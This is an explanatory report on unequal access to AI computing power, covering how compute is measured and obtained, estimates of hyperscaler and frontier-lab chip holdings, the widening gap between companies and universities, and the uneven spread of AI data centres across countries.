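# Unequal access to computing power for AI, and the case for alliances across sectors to narrow it

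## Computing power in AI and the ways of getting it

Compute is the processing capacity used to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. It comes from specialised chips, which large data centres hold by the thousand. Modern AI depends on compute as heavily as on data and skilled staff. A few companies in a few countries own most of the world's supply, while most universities, small organisations and poorer countries have very little. Researchers call this difference in access the compute gap or compute divide.

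Proposals for narrowing the gap in access to computing power fall into three camps. The first wants a cross-sector alliance in which governments, companies, universities and foundations supply compute together and share it by agreed rules. The second wants countries and public institutions to own the hardware. The third would spend on skills, data and practical use before buying many chips. Which camp is right depends partly on what a given amount of compute lets its user do, which ranges from asking a chatbot a question to training one that rivals the best.

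### Chips and units

The AI model behind a chatbot is a long list of numbers called parameters, often billions of them. To produce a reply, a computer turns the user's words into numbers, multiplies them by the parameters and adds up the results, layer after layer. Each multiplication is simple, and most do not depend on one another, so a machine can do many at the same time. A laptop's main processor has a handful of powerful cores suited to varied instructions, while a graphics processing unit (GPU) has thousands of simple cores that perform the same arithmetic at once. Engineers first built GPUs to draw video-game images, which requires similar arithmetic. The technical notes *LLM training* describe the "tensor cores" inside GPUs, which are circuits that multiply two arrays of numbers and add a third to the result. Google's tensor processing unit (TPU) is a rival design for the same job.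 Both are called accelerators.

AI computing is measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each one arithmetic step on decimal numbers. NVIDIA, the leading designer of AI chips, lists its H100 GPU at 1,979 trillion operations a second for numbers stored in 16 bits. That figure assumes that half of the parameters in a calculation are zeros, which the chip can skip. Ordinary "dense" calculations run at no more than about 989 trillion operations a second, which is the more useful figure for most purposes.

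People who rent out or award compute usually count in GPU-hours, one GPU running for one hour. At 989 trillion operations a second, an H100 could perform about 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations in an hour. It never quite does, because chips spend part of every second waiting for numbers to arrive from memory or from other chips. Forty per cent of full speed is a reasonable assumption for a large training run. A thousand H100s running for 30 days would then deliver:

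1,000 GPUs × 720 hours × 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations × 0.4 ≈ 10²⁴ operations

The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁵ operations, above which it presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities". The developer then has to notify the European Commission and assess the model's risks. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission, describes how to estimate the number of operations used in training, either from the hardware, as above, or from the size of the model and its training data. A common rule of thumb for the second method is six operations per parameter for each token (a word or a fragment of one). Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 2.4 trillion tokens therefore takes about 10²⁴ operations, which the thousand GPUs could complete in roughly a month.

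Counting chips raises a different problem, since a new chip may do several times the work of an old one. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a public set of estimates from a research group that tracks the AI industry, converts chip counts into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak rate of dense 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the H100's peak rate, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The conversion is useful for adding up a company's holdings, but it leaves out memory and the speed of the links between chips, which matter a great deal for training.

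### Training, fine-tuning and inference

Training builds a model from data. The model's parameters start as random numbers. The computer predicts the next token in a piece of text, compares the prediction with the actual token, adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this across trillions of tokens. On the assumptions above, a single H100 would need about 800 years to perform 10²⁵ operations, and ten thousand H100s would need about a month.

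Memory is the other reason for using many chips. Storing a parameter in 16 bits takes two bytes, but during training the computer also has to store the correction to each parameter and a running record of earlier corrections. *LLM training* cites a 2020 figure from Microsoft that a GPU with 40 gigabytes of memory could train a model of only 1.2 billion parameters, or about 32 bytes for each. At that rate, the 70-billion-parameter model would need 28 H100s, with 80 gigabytes each, for memory alone. Engineers have since reduced the figure, but a large model still does not fit on one chip.

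Chips that share a training run have to exchange results at every step, and a slow connection holds up all of them. This is why developers prefer to train in one place, and why NVIDIA sells special links that move 900 gigabytes a second between neighbouring H100s, about seven times the rate of the standard connection inside a server. In a paper on data-centre power, Esha Choukse, Brijesh Warrier and colleagues give the example of OpenAI, which expanded its clusters to 7,500 GPU servers to train models such as GPT-3. A thousand GPUs spread over a hundred universities are far less useful for training a large model than a thousand in one hall, even though both count as the same number of H100-equivalents.

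When the EU drafted the AI Act, pre-training, the model's first pass over a mass of text, accounted for 90 to 99 per cent of training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. Developers now also use a lot of compute on later stages, such as generating artificial training data and rewarding the model for sound reasoning. A university that wants to study how developers build the best models therefore needs compute for more than one large training run.

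Fine-tuning is further training that adapts a trained model to a particular task, language or place. It uses far less data than the original training. The least demanding methods freeze the existing parameters and train a small add-on, so they often need only one or a few GPUs. Adjusting every parameter of a large model takes nearly as much memory as the original training, and therefore dozens of chips.

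Inference is running the finished model to answer requests. The parameters no longer change, so the computer only has to run the model once for each token it produces, at about two operations per parameter. In 16-bit form, the 70-billion-parameter model takes up 140 gigabytes and fits on two H100s. Compressing the parameters to four bits each lets it fit on one. Choukse and colleagues note that inference handles one or a few requests at a time and needs fewer chips and links than training.

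A public AI service needs more computing power than a single user does, because each conversation takes up its own memory and thousands may run at once. *Distributed inference*, a handbook from the software company Modular, recommends spreading the work over several GPUs when traffic is heavy, conversations are long or the model is too big for one chip. As use grows, inference could eventually take more compute than training, according to the World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* (2025). The bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) points out that models that forecast crop yields or score loan applications, by contrast, often need only a laptop, free software and local data. The compute gap mostly concerns generative AI, which produces text, images or code.

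### Ways of getting compute

An organisation that needs compute can buy its own chips, which gives it exclusive use and control of them and lets it keep its data on its own premises. It also has to pay upfront. The World Bank's 2025 report puts the price of one NVIDIA Blackwell GPU, the generation after the H100, at $30,000 to $40,000, and the buildings, cooling and networks cost extra. The owner must schedule jobs, arrange backups and replace the hardware every few years, and cannot add a thousand chips for a busy week. Ownership suits steady, heavy workloads and users with strict rules about where data may go.

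Most organisations rent computing power from a cloud company rather than buying their own chips. They pay by the hour, can scale up or down quickly, and leave maintenance to the provider. Renting becomes expensive if they need many chips for a long time. The provider may also charge for moving large amounts of data out, and software written around its services can be hard to move elsewhere. Leading AI developers rent too. According to Epoch AI, in early 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic rented most of the compute they used from companies such as Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon and Google. Both had the money to sign very large contracts.

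Those who cannot pay for compute may receive it as a grant. An allocation is an amount of computing time, usually on a public or university machine, that a committee awards to applicants. Cloud credits are prepaid or donated funds that can be spent only on one company's rented computers. Governments sometimes issue similar vouchers; South Korea's programme gave start-ups up to $33,000 to spend on local cloud platforms. Recipients can do almost anything a paying customer can until the grant runs out.

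The last route is to use a model that someone else runs, which requires no access to chips. The user sends data to the model and receives the result through an application programming interface, a connection between one piece of software and another. People who do not write software can do the same through a chatbot's web page. This is the cheapest way to start and often gives access to the most capable models. But users never hold the model's parameters, so they cannot study how it arrives at an answer or keep a copy if the provider changes it.

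| Route | Train a new model | Modify a model | Inspect its parameters | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own the chips | Yes, up to the size of the cluster | Yes, if the user has the parameters | Yes, if the user has the parameters | Upfront cost, staff, ageing hardware |
| Rent from a cloud company | Yes, while the money lasts | As above | As above | Cost over long periods, dependence on the provider |
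| Allocation or credits | Yes, within the grant | As above | As above | Size and length of the grant, eligibility |
| Interface to someone else's model | No | Sometimes, on the provider's terms | No | Provider sets prices and can withdraw the model |

Inspecting a model requires access to its parameters as well as computing power. A laboratory with ten thousand GPUs still cannot inspect a model whose developer keeps the parameters secret. It has to train its own or use an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download. A programme that provides only computing power may therefore leave researchers unable to examine the systems they most want to understand.

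In practice, people combine these routes. The World Bank's 2026 report describes a hypothetical software developer in São Paulo building an application that identifies crop diseases from photographs. She writes code with Anthropic's Claude Code, which she can only query. The application itself uses a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, running on servers she rents from a cloud provider, so she owns no AI chips and may never need to. If that model is one of DeepSeek's open-weight releases, she can adapt it to Brazilian crops and move it to another provider if the price goes up.

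### Data, staff and power

The developer does need pictures of diseased Brazilian plants. The amount of data is one of the two quantities that determine the number of operations in the rule of thumb for training, but the content of the data matters as much as the volume. The World Bank's 2026 report describes a medical AI tool in Nigeria that recommended far too many laboratory tests because it had been trained on records from high-income countries, where doctors order more tests. Training on the same data with a larger cluster would have produced the same bias. Correcting it required collecting Nigerian records, which is slow work for clinics and statisticians that GPUs do little to speed up.

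Staff are the next constraint. Someone has to divide jobs among chips, notice when they fail, secure the data and control spending, and people learn much of this from each other because it isn't in any manual. The World Bank's 2025 report finds that cloud credits frequently go underused in developing countries, mainly because too few people have these skills. Donated compute is therefore unlikely to be a quick fix where such staff are scarce.

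Locally installed hardware also needs steady electricity. An H100 can draw up to 700 watts, and Epoch AI estimates that a data centre's total demand is roughly twice that of its chips, so a thousand H100s need about 1.4 megawatts around the clock. When the power fails, a training run stops and has to resume from the last saved copy. Users who rent computing power abroad don't have to power the chips, but they depend on a good internet connection, which often fails in the same places as the electricity. The World Bank groups these needs as "four Cs": connectivity, compute, context (meaning local data) and competency. If any one of them is almost entirely missing, the other three achieve very little.

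### Two gaps

The phrase "compute gap" covers two problems. The first is the gap between organisations, above all between the largest technology companies and everyone else, including well-known universities in rich countries. These universities have reliable power, fast internet, able staff and a choice of cloud providers, but they lack the money. A company can pay for chips with revenue from AI or with money from investors who expect that revenue, while a university department has no comparable income. According to the *Annual AI Governance Report 2025* from the ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technologies, large investors in compute discover new capabilities first and keep a lead, while smaller ones compete with rivals that have economies of scale, proprietary technology and operations at several stages of the business. Companies with more users also collect more data, which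 improves their next model.

The World Bank's 2025 report lists other causes of the gap between countries: unreliable or expensive electricity, weak internet links, small local markets, investors' fear of political and regulatory surprises, and the emigration of trained engineers. Some obstacles are administrative, such as procurement rules that stop public agencies from buying cloud services. Others are outside the country's control, such as foreign restrictions on chip exports. Even a well-funded company in a poor country can face all of these obstacles.

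The gaps overlap, most severely for a university in a low-income country, which lacks both the funds and the local conditions it needs. One gap can also narrow without the other. If an American company builds a large data centre in a poorer country, that country's installed capacity jumps, but its universities may gain nothing if the company reserves the chips for customers elsewhere. A country with few chips can still give its researchers good access by paying for cloud services abroad. Counts of chips by owner and by location therefore measure different things, and neither directly shows who can use the chips.

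## The gap between companies and universities

Five American companies, known as hyperscalers for the size of their data centres, own most of the world's AI compute: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Epoch AI estimates that they held 71 per cent of the total at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google alone had the equivalent of about five million H100s, roughly a quarter of the world's supply. Almost four million of those came from its own TPUs. The sixth-largest owner is probably CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips and has the equivalent of about 850,000 H100s.

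### How the estimate works

The five companies rarely disclose how many chips they buy, so Epoch AI estimates the number from sales. According to its *Methodology*, analysts divide the revenue that chip designers report by an average price per chip to get a rough number of chips sold, then split that number among the buyers.

NVIDIA's chips make up most of the world's AI compute, and NVIDIA has told investors several times that its top four or five customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue. The analysts estimated each customer's share by averaging published estimates from Bloomberg and the research firm Omdia. This gave Microsoft about 21 per cent of NVIDIA's data-centre sales in 2024, Meta 11 per cent, and Amazon and Google 8 per cent each. The analysts then compared these shares with what the companies spend on buildings and equipment. Meta's spending grew so fast in 2025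 that a constant 11 per cent would have meant it was spending a smaller share of its budget on NVIDIA chips during an AI boom. That looked wrong, so they raised Meta's share to about 13 per cent. They also allowed for discounts, because a hyperscaler that pays 5 to 10 per cent less than other buyers gets 3 to 6 per cent more chips per dollar than the average price implies.

Chips that the hyperscalers design for themselves are easier to assign to an owner. The analysts count all TPUs as Google's and all Trainium chips as Amazon's, since neither company seems to have delivered many to outside buyers before 2026. They then run their model many times, with different plausible values for each uncertain input, and use the median result as the final figure.

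Two figures lower than 71 per cent are also in circulation. The first, around 60 per cent, is the hyperscalers' share of NVIDIA's chips, which readers can easily mistake for their share of all AI chips. Their overall share is higher because they also own chips they designed themselves. The second figure, "about two-thirds", comes from a note that Epoch AI published when the data were new. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026), on 15 April 2026 the analysts corrected an error that had counted Oracle's NVIDIA chips twice, once under Oracle and once under "Other". The error had inflated the world total by about a million H100-equivalents, or 5 per cent. Removing the duplicates raises two-thirds to about 70 per cent, so the correction probably explains most of the difference.

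Some other revisions were larger. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) for its chip-sales data, the basis for the ownership figures, records a 36 per cent increase in estimated TPU capacity in January 2026. Two months later, Epoch AI cut its estimate for Amazon's Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million because Amazon had disclosed a figure. Since the underlying estimates change this much, the 71 per cent figure is best read as about 70 per cent.

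The count also leaves out NVIDIA's unsold stock, worth $21 billion at the end of 2025, though this makes little difference to who controls working chips. It can overstate a hyperscaler's holdings in any one quarter by including chips that are still at the factory that builds the servers. It understates Meta's holdings because it omits the chips Meta designs for itself, of which the company has installed hundreds of thousands. Smuggling adds more doubt, since between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents may have reached mainland China in 2024 and 2025 in breach of American export controls. None of this comes close to overturning the finding that five companies own well over half.

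The figure is also a year old. Epoch AI left out the first quarter of 2026 because it had not yet finalised the data, and the market has grown a great deal since. Josh You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5 times a year. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts TPU shipments in the third quarter of 2026 at two million H100-equivalents, half of Google's entire TPU stock at the end of 2025. That points to a larger share for Google. But Anthropic ordered $21 billion worth of TPUs to own outright, and at the end of 2025 NVIDIA's sales were growing fastest among customers outside the top five, so the hyperscalers' share could have risen or fallen in 2026.

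### Owning and using

OpenAI and Anthropic are among the world's largest users of compute, and they rent almost all of it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers could use in December 2025, whether or not they owned it.

| Developer | Compute used (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Mostly rented from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
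| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Mostly rented from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Mostly Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Mostly its own data centres |

The OpenAI figure is among the most reliable, because OpenAI disclosed that its data centres drew 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts that power into chips using the mix of models that NVIDIA was selling at the time. As a check, it also makes an estimate from the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing that year, and gets nearly the same figure, 1.64 million. The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta are much wider because nobody outside those companies knows how they divide their chips between AI research and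 other uses.

Together the five developers used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Sellers had delivered around 20 million by then, but chips take time to install. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) assumes a delay of three months, which means about 16 million were running and the five developers used a little under 40 per cent of them. With a delay of six months, only 12 million would have been running and the five would have used about half. The five therefore probably used less than half of the running total, but this depends on the installation delay, which nobody has measured well across the industry.

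Much of the rest is used for work that has little to do with chatbots. Meta and Google use large models to choose posts, videos and advertisements for their users. Google says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers as well as companies using Google's own models. Some of the remainder goes to smaller developers, firms running open-weight models, and users of AI in biology or robotics.

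Universities can rent chips from four of the five hyperscalers, and OpenAI's history shows that an organisation can become one of the largest users of compute without owning a data centre. But renting on that scale is expensive. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing from July to September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. University departments that rent by the hour compete with these companies for chips. The price of a GPU-hour rose by about 30 per cent in the early months of 2026, and Epoch AI considers OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause.

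### What universities have

The ownership data does not list universities separately. Any chips they own fall under "Other", a category that, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, includes dozens of small cloud companies, projects backed by governments outside the United States, and the American national laboratories. Figures for universities therefore have to come from surveys and the universities' own announcements.

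Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed academic AI researchers in 2024 and found that a typical respondent could use about four GPUs at a time, and that 85 per cent had no budget for cloud computing. Allen and Taufer (2026) cite both findings in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*. The lack of a cloud budget may matter more, because someone with four GPUs and some cloud money can rent forty for a week when an experiment needs them, while someone without the money has to shrink the experiment or wait.

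A university has more computing power than any one of its researchers, but far less than a large technology company. *Expanding Academia’s Role in Public Sector AI* (2024), a brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), lists purchases that placed three universities among the best equipped in the world at the time: 384 H100 GPUs at Harvard, 600 at the University of Texas at Austin and 300 at Princeton. In the week of Princeton's announcement, Meta said it would buy 350,000. Because a whole campus shares a university's chips, each researcher gets only a few. According to the brief, the typical academic with access to compute has between one and eight GPUs, which fits the survey.

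The gap is also widening. *Survey of HPC in US Research Institutions* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared the computing clusters of more than 50 leading American universities with those of national laboratories and industry. University capacity was growing by about 18 per cent a year, national laboratory capacity by 43 per cent and industry capacity by 78 per cent. At those rates, university capacity doubles in about four years and industry capacity in 14 months. The ratio of industry to university capacity grows by half every year, or nearly eightfold in five years.

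These growth rates cover large, permanent installations with at least 100 GPUs or 100 trillion operations a second. Shu and colleagues left out short-term cloud grants, so a university that relies on donated credits has more computing power than their survey shows. Industry's share of AI chips in particular is probably higher than 78 per cent. Their industrial category includes the supercomputers of aerospace, energy and drug companies, whereas Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025.

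Some universities are investing heavily. Texas A&M is spending $45 million on a cluster of 760 NVIDIA GPUs of the H100's generation. Shu and colleagues expect it to be one of the most powerful AI machines at any North American university. The cluster costs about $59,000 per GPU, well above the price of the chip itself. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using more than two thousand times as much computing power as this cluster will provide.

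Universities also now build few of the best-known models. Researchers track "notable" models, meaning ones that set a record, attract many citations or find wide use. Until 2014 academia produced more of these each year than anyone else, according to Stanford HAI. In 2023 industry produced 51 and academia 15. Allen and Taufer report that industry produced nearly 90 per cent of notable models in 2024, and that Epoch AI identified none from academia.

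The lists exaggerate the decline somewhat. They favour widely used models, and therefore companies with products to sell, and they don't count academic ideas that companies later build into larger models. Cost still explains much of the decline. A university department could easily have afforded the computing for Google's first transformer, the design behind today's language models. Stanford HAI estimates that Google spent less than $1,000 on it in 2017, and almost $200 million on computing for Gemini Ultra in 2023.

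Higher pay also draws people away from universities. In 2011 new American PhDs in AI were about equally likely to go to universities or companies, and by 2020 nearly 70 per cent chose companies. The same brief gives average pay of $113,000 for an American computer science professor and $335,000 for a research scientist at a company such as Meta. Compute is part of the attraction too, since researchers can run large experiments at a company. It is hard to say how much of the movement is due to compute and how much to salaries, and giving universities more GPUs would not raise salaries.

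### The gap among universities

Universities differ widely in their means. The Computing Research Association's annual Taulbee Survey collects data on staff, students and money from North American computing departments. Allen and Taufer used its figures for 57 American departments that award PhDs. Median research spending at these departments rose by about 50 per cent between 2020 and 2025, before adjusting for inflation. In the last of those years, the growth came from the departments that spent the most. Spending at the 90th percentile, which only one department in ten exceeds, rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million, while spending at the 25th percentile, which a quarter of departments fall below, hardly changed.

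The 60 per cent rise in one year needs some caution, because only about six of the 57 departments are above the 90th percentile and two or three very large grants could change the figure a lot. But the pattern fits what happened to public funding. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the main American funder of academic computing research, kept its total spending steady in the 2025 financial year but made about 20 per cent fewer new grants. The share of applications it funded fell from 26 to 19 per cent, so fewer applicants shared the new money.

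Spending on computing research also varies by location. The NSF runs EPSCoR, the Established Program to Stimulate Competitive Research, for states that have won little of its funding, many of them largely rural. Allen and Taufer compared 146 American universities classed as R1, the category for the most research-active universities in the standard Carnegie Classification. In the 2024 financial year, median spending on computing research was $6.1 million at those in EPSCoR states and $14.9 million at the rest. The comparison leaves out many American colleges that do some research.

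The medians are not adjusted for size, and a smaller university would spend less even if each of its researchers were equally well funded. Research spending is also not the same as compute, because much of it pays for salaries and students, but it does show who could afford a cluster or the staff to run one.

Universities also need money to apply for funding. A large university has an office that prepares budgets, finds partners and checks the rules, while a professor at a small one may do all of this between classes. In March 2026 the US Department of Energy opened a $293 million competition for AI in science with a first deadline about six weeks away, which a university with a team already in place could meet. Allen and Taufer suggest that researchers in EPSCoR states may find it easier to join such projects than to lead them, because leading requires equipment and administrators that they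 are still trying to get. Shared national computers could make up for some of this, though researchers at R1 universities are their heaviest users.

### Four GPUs and a frontier model

A calculation gives a sense of the distance between a typical academic and a leading developer. Suppose the typical respondent's four GPUs are all H100s, each capable of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and that they run at 40 per cent of full speed. Training a model with 10²⁶ operations would then take:

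4 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 1.6 × 10¹⁵ operations a second

10²⁶ ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 6.3 × 10¹⁰ seconds ≈ 2,000 years

This is on the high side for a leading model. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, including some that advanced the frontier. A model that needed only a tenth as many would still keep the four GPUs busy for 200 years. The same arithmetic gives these times for larger groups of chips:

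| Chips (H100s or equivalent) | Time for 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|
| 4: typical academic in the 2024 survey | 2,000 years |
| 300: Princeton's purchase | 26 years |
| 760: Texas A&M's cluster | 10 years |
| 350,000: Meta's 2024 purchase | 8 days |
| 1.74 million: everything OpenAI used at the end of 2025 | 40 hours |

The last row is a theoretical limit, because about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to answering users' requests, and chips spread across many sites cannot work efficiently on one training run.

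Renting GPUs would solve the problem of time, but cost would still be a problem. The run needs about 70 million GPU-hours, which would cost about $140 million at $2 an hour, the price Epoch AI assumes for CoreWeave's H100s in 2025. That is three times the yearly research spending of a computing department at the 90th percentile, and about 23 years' spending for the median R1 university in an EPSCoR state.

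The estimate of 2,000 years could be too high or too low. An H100 works about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so a team that managed to train entirely in 8 bits would need about 1,000 years. But the estimate also leaves out memory, which limits the size of the model. Four H100s have 320 gigabytes in total, and standard training takes about 16 bytes per parameter, before counting intermediate results. They could therefore train a model of at most about 20 billion parameters, even with unlimited time.

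Better algorithms help everyone, but they do not let universities catch up with companies. Developers keep finding ways to get a better model from the same number of operations, and Kaplan writes that this has contributed more than anything else to the growth in models' abilities in recent years. A university can therefore train a better model each year on the same four GPUs. Companies, however, apply the same improvements to far more chips and keep some of their own discoveries secret. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

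The largest omission is the cost of experiments. The calculation covers a single training run that works the first time, but developers try many designs, data mixtures and settings before they commit to one. Most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to such experiments rather than final training runs, according to Epoch AI. A university that could afford the final run would still need more than twice that compute to work the way OpenAI does.

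Academics face the same problem on a smaller scale. In 30 days, four H100s perform about 4 × 10²¹ operations, enough to train a model with one billion parameters on nearly 700 billion tokens. That is a respectable small model, good enough for many research questions. But to learn why it behaves as it does, a researcher has to change something and train it again, and training ten versions on the same four GPUs takes most of a year.

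## The gap between countries

The best-known map of AI computing by country is based on cloud companies' published lists of the chips they rent out in each city. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins (2024) made the map in *Compute North vs. Compute South* to find out which governments could regulate AI through data centres within their borders, so it shows where chips are but not who can use them.

### The Oxford census

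The researchers, two of them at the University of Oxford, chose six companies that have most of the cloud market between them: Amazon, Microsoft and Google from the United States, and Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent from China. In October 2023 they listed all the companies' "cloud regions". A region is a group of connected data centres in one area, and customers have to choose a region when they rent a GPU. They found 187 regions in 39 countries.

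For each region, the researchers noted whether customers could rent any of five NVIDIA chips. Three were successive flagships: the V100 from 2017, the A100 from 2020 and the H100. The other two, the H800 and A800, were versions NVIDIA designed to get round American limits on exports to China, and no company offered them anywhere. A total of 101 regions in 30 countries had at least one of the flagships.

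The researchers then sorted countries by the best chip on offer. They classed the A100 and H100 as fit for training, and the V100 as more suitable for inference because it may be too slow to train a modern model but can still run one.

| Group | Best chip on offer | Number of countries, October 2023 | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute North | A100 or H100 | 17 | United States, China, France, India, Japan |
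| Compute South | V100 | 13 | Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa, Switzerland |
| Compute Desert | None | All the rest | Kenya, Nigeria, Finland, United Arab Emirates |

The names fit some countries only loosely. Lehdonvirta and colleagues write that the Compute Desert contains all the world's low-income and lower-middle-income countries, but the World Bank classifies India, which is in the Compute North, as lower-middle-income. The Compute Desert also includes some rich countries, such as Finland, which had no commercial cloud region with GPUs in 2023. Yet Finland hosts LUMI, a supercomputer with 11,912 GPUs that several European governments share. The census covered only commercial clouds, so it left LUMI out.

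A country needed just one region with A100s to join the top group, however few chips that region had. The researchers asked ten experts, including three from the cloud companies, how many chips the regions had, and none would or could give a number. The experts agreed that American regions probably had more of any given chip than regions elsewhere. China had 27 regions with GPUs and the United States 22, but most of the Chinese ones offered only V100s. Eight of the nine regions with H100s were American, and the ninth was in the Netherlands.

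American export controls explain why China had older chips, but not why Brazil and Indonesia did. The interviewees suggested that cloud companies built their largest clusters near the first big customers for training, who were American, and then had little reason to build more elsewhere, because developers in other countries could send training jobs to the United States with hardly any loss of speed. Inference benefits more from nearby chips, since a voice assistant feels slow if every reply has to cross an ocean. This would account for the wider spread of V100s. If training works well at a distance, a shortage of training chips at home matters less than it appears to on the map, provided that people can pay for chips abroad.

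Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu repeated the census for *AI Compute Sovereignty* (2025), using data from the end of 2024 and adding the European companies Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, they counted 225 regions, of which 132 had AI accelerators. Those 132 were in 33 countries, 24 with hardware fit for training and nine with hardware fit only for inference.

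The new companies explain little of the rise from 101 regions to 132, because European firms ran only six of the regions. Argentina, Chile and Peru each had one region with V100s in 2023, but in the update Brazil was the only South American country with any AI chips in a public cloud. South Africa was the only one in Africa. A country that has one region with one old type of chip can move into the desert when a single company retires that chip.

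### Why the number of countries varies

Published accounts of the update give different counts of the countries that have AI computing. A New York Times article that the NZ Herald reprinted in 2025 gives 32, ITPro gives 33, and the consulting firm Deloitte quotes the Oxford Internet Institute's figure of 34.

The reports seem to describe almost the same data centres. The newspaper counts 87 AI computing hubs run by American companies, 39 by Chinese companies and six by European ones, which adds up to ITPro's 132. ITPro and Deloitte also agree that 24 countries have chips fit for training. The difference in the country totals therefore probably comes from how the researchers or their readers assigned regions to countries. The first census listed Hong Kong separately from mainland China, partly because it has its own legal system. It also listed Taiwan separately. Merging or splitting one territory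 changes the total by one. Corrections between drafts of the paper could account for the rest.

The choice of which companies to count can change the total by more. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that worked with the Oxford team, now collects similar data automatically from seven cloud companies. It has added Baidu but doesn't yet cover Huawei, so a country whose only AI chips are in a Huawei data centre will be missing. The OECD also classes the V100 as good enough for fine-tuning as well as inference. By that classification, a country in the Compute South could adapt an open-weight model to its own language without sending the work abroad.

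### Counting capacity

In the 2025 update, the countries of the European Union had 27 regions with AI accelerators and the United States had 26. However, the OECD's *The geography of AI compute* acknowledges that the census method records which types of chip a location offers but cannot show how many. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, estimates that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together have less computing power than one site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Amazon runs for Anthropic.

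The United States had almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters in May 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment. That figure is 18 months old, and the United States and its rivals have built a great deal since. It is also probably less reliable for China than for the United States. One of the Oxford team's interviewees thought any restricted chips reaching China would go into private clusters, where they would attract less attention than in a public cloud.

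*Compute*, a chapter of the World Bank's 2025 report, finds that high-income countries had 77 per cent of the world's co-location data-centre capacity in June 2025. Upper-middle-income countries had 18 per cent, lower-middle-income countries 5 per cent and low-income countries less than 0.1 per cent. A co-location centre rents space and power to other companies, which install their own servers. The figures leave out the enormous sites that companies such as Google and Meta build for themselves, though the 77 per cent is often quoted as a share of "data-centre capacity". They also cover more than AI, because they measure capacity in megawatts of power, and a megawatt may supply servers that hold payment records as easily as a row of GPUs.

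The more closely a measure relates to AI, the larger the American share becomes, except when it counts places instead of capacity:

| Measure | American share | What it leaves out | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud regions with AI accelerators, end of 2024 | 20% | Number of chips; private and government clusters | ITPro |
| Co-location capacity in megawatts, June 2025 | Nearly 40% | Data centres that companies build for their own use; type of chip | World Bank |
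| Capacity of the 500 fastest listed supercomputers, June 2025 | About 50% | Machines whose owners don't enter them in the ranking | World Bank |
| Advanced AI clusters, May 2025 | Almost 75% | Clusters that owners keep secret | Carnegie Endowment |

For comparison, the United States has 4 per cent of the world's people and 27 per cent of its economic output. High-income countries together produce a little under two-thirds of world output. They have 77 per cent of co-location capacity, which is somewhat more than their share of output, and 97 per cent of listed supercomputer capacity, which is far more. The World Bank considers China's recorded 2 per cent of supercomputer capacity an underestimate, and correcting it would lower the high-income countries' share.

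None of these measures adjusts for population. In the 2023 census, Singapore had five regions with GPUs and India had three, although India has more than 200 times as many people. By a rough calculation from the World Bank's figures, co-location capacity per person is several hundred times higher in high-income countries, which have about 18 per cent of the world's population, than in low-income countries, which have 9 per cent. No comparable figure exists for AI chips, but the difference is probably larger, because older and more ordinary equipment has spread more evenly.

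### Renting from abroad

The available figures suggest that researchers and companies in poor countries rent little computing power from abroad, so renting probably does little to narrow the gap seen in maps of data centres. American companies account for about 87 per cent of the world's exports of cloud computing. In 2023 an estimated 84 per cent of American cloud exports went to high-income countries, 14 per cent to upper-middle-income countries and 2 per cent to lower-middle-income countries, while the share recorded for low-income countries rounds to zero.

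Those percentages come from trade statistics, which capture only part of the cloud services sold across borders. Official American cloud exports came to $8.3 billion in 2023, equal to 4 per cent of the revenue of the three biggest cloud companies, but those companies' real sales abroad were surely much larger. The statistics also omit very small flows between pairs of countries, which makes use in the poorest countries hard to measure. The split between rich and poor countries is so lopsided that better data would probably show the same general pattern. However, the statistics cover all cloud services and don't directly measure the use of GPUs.

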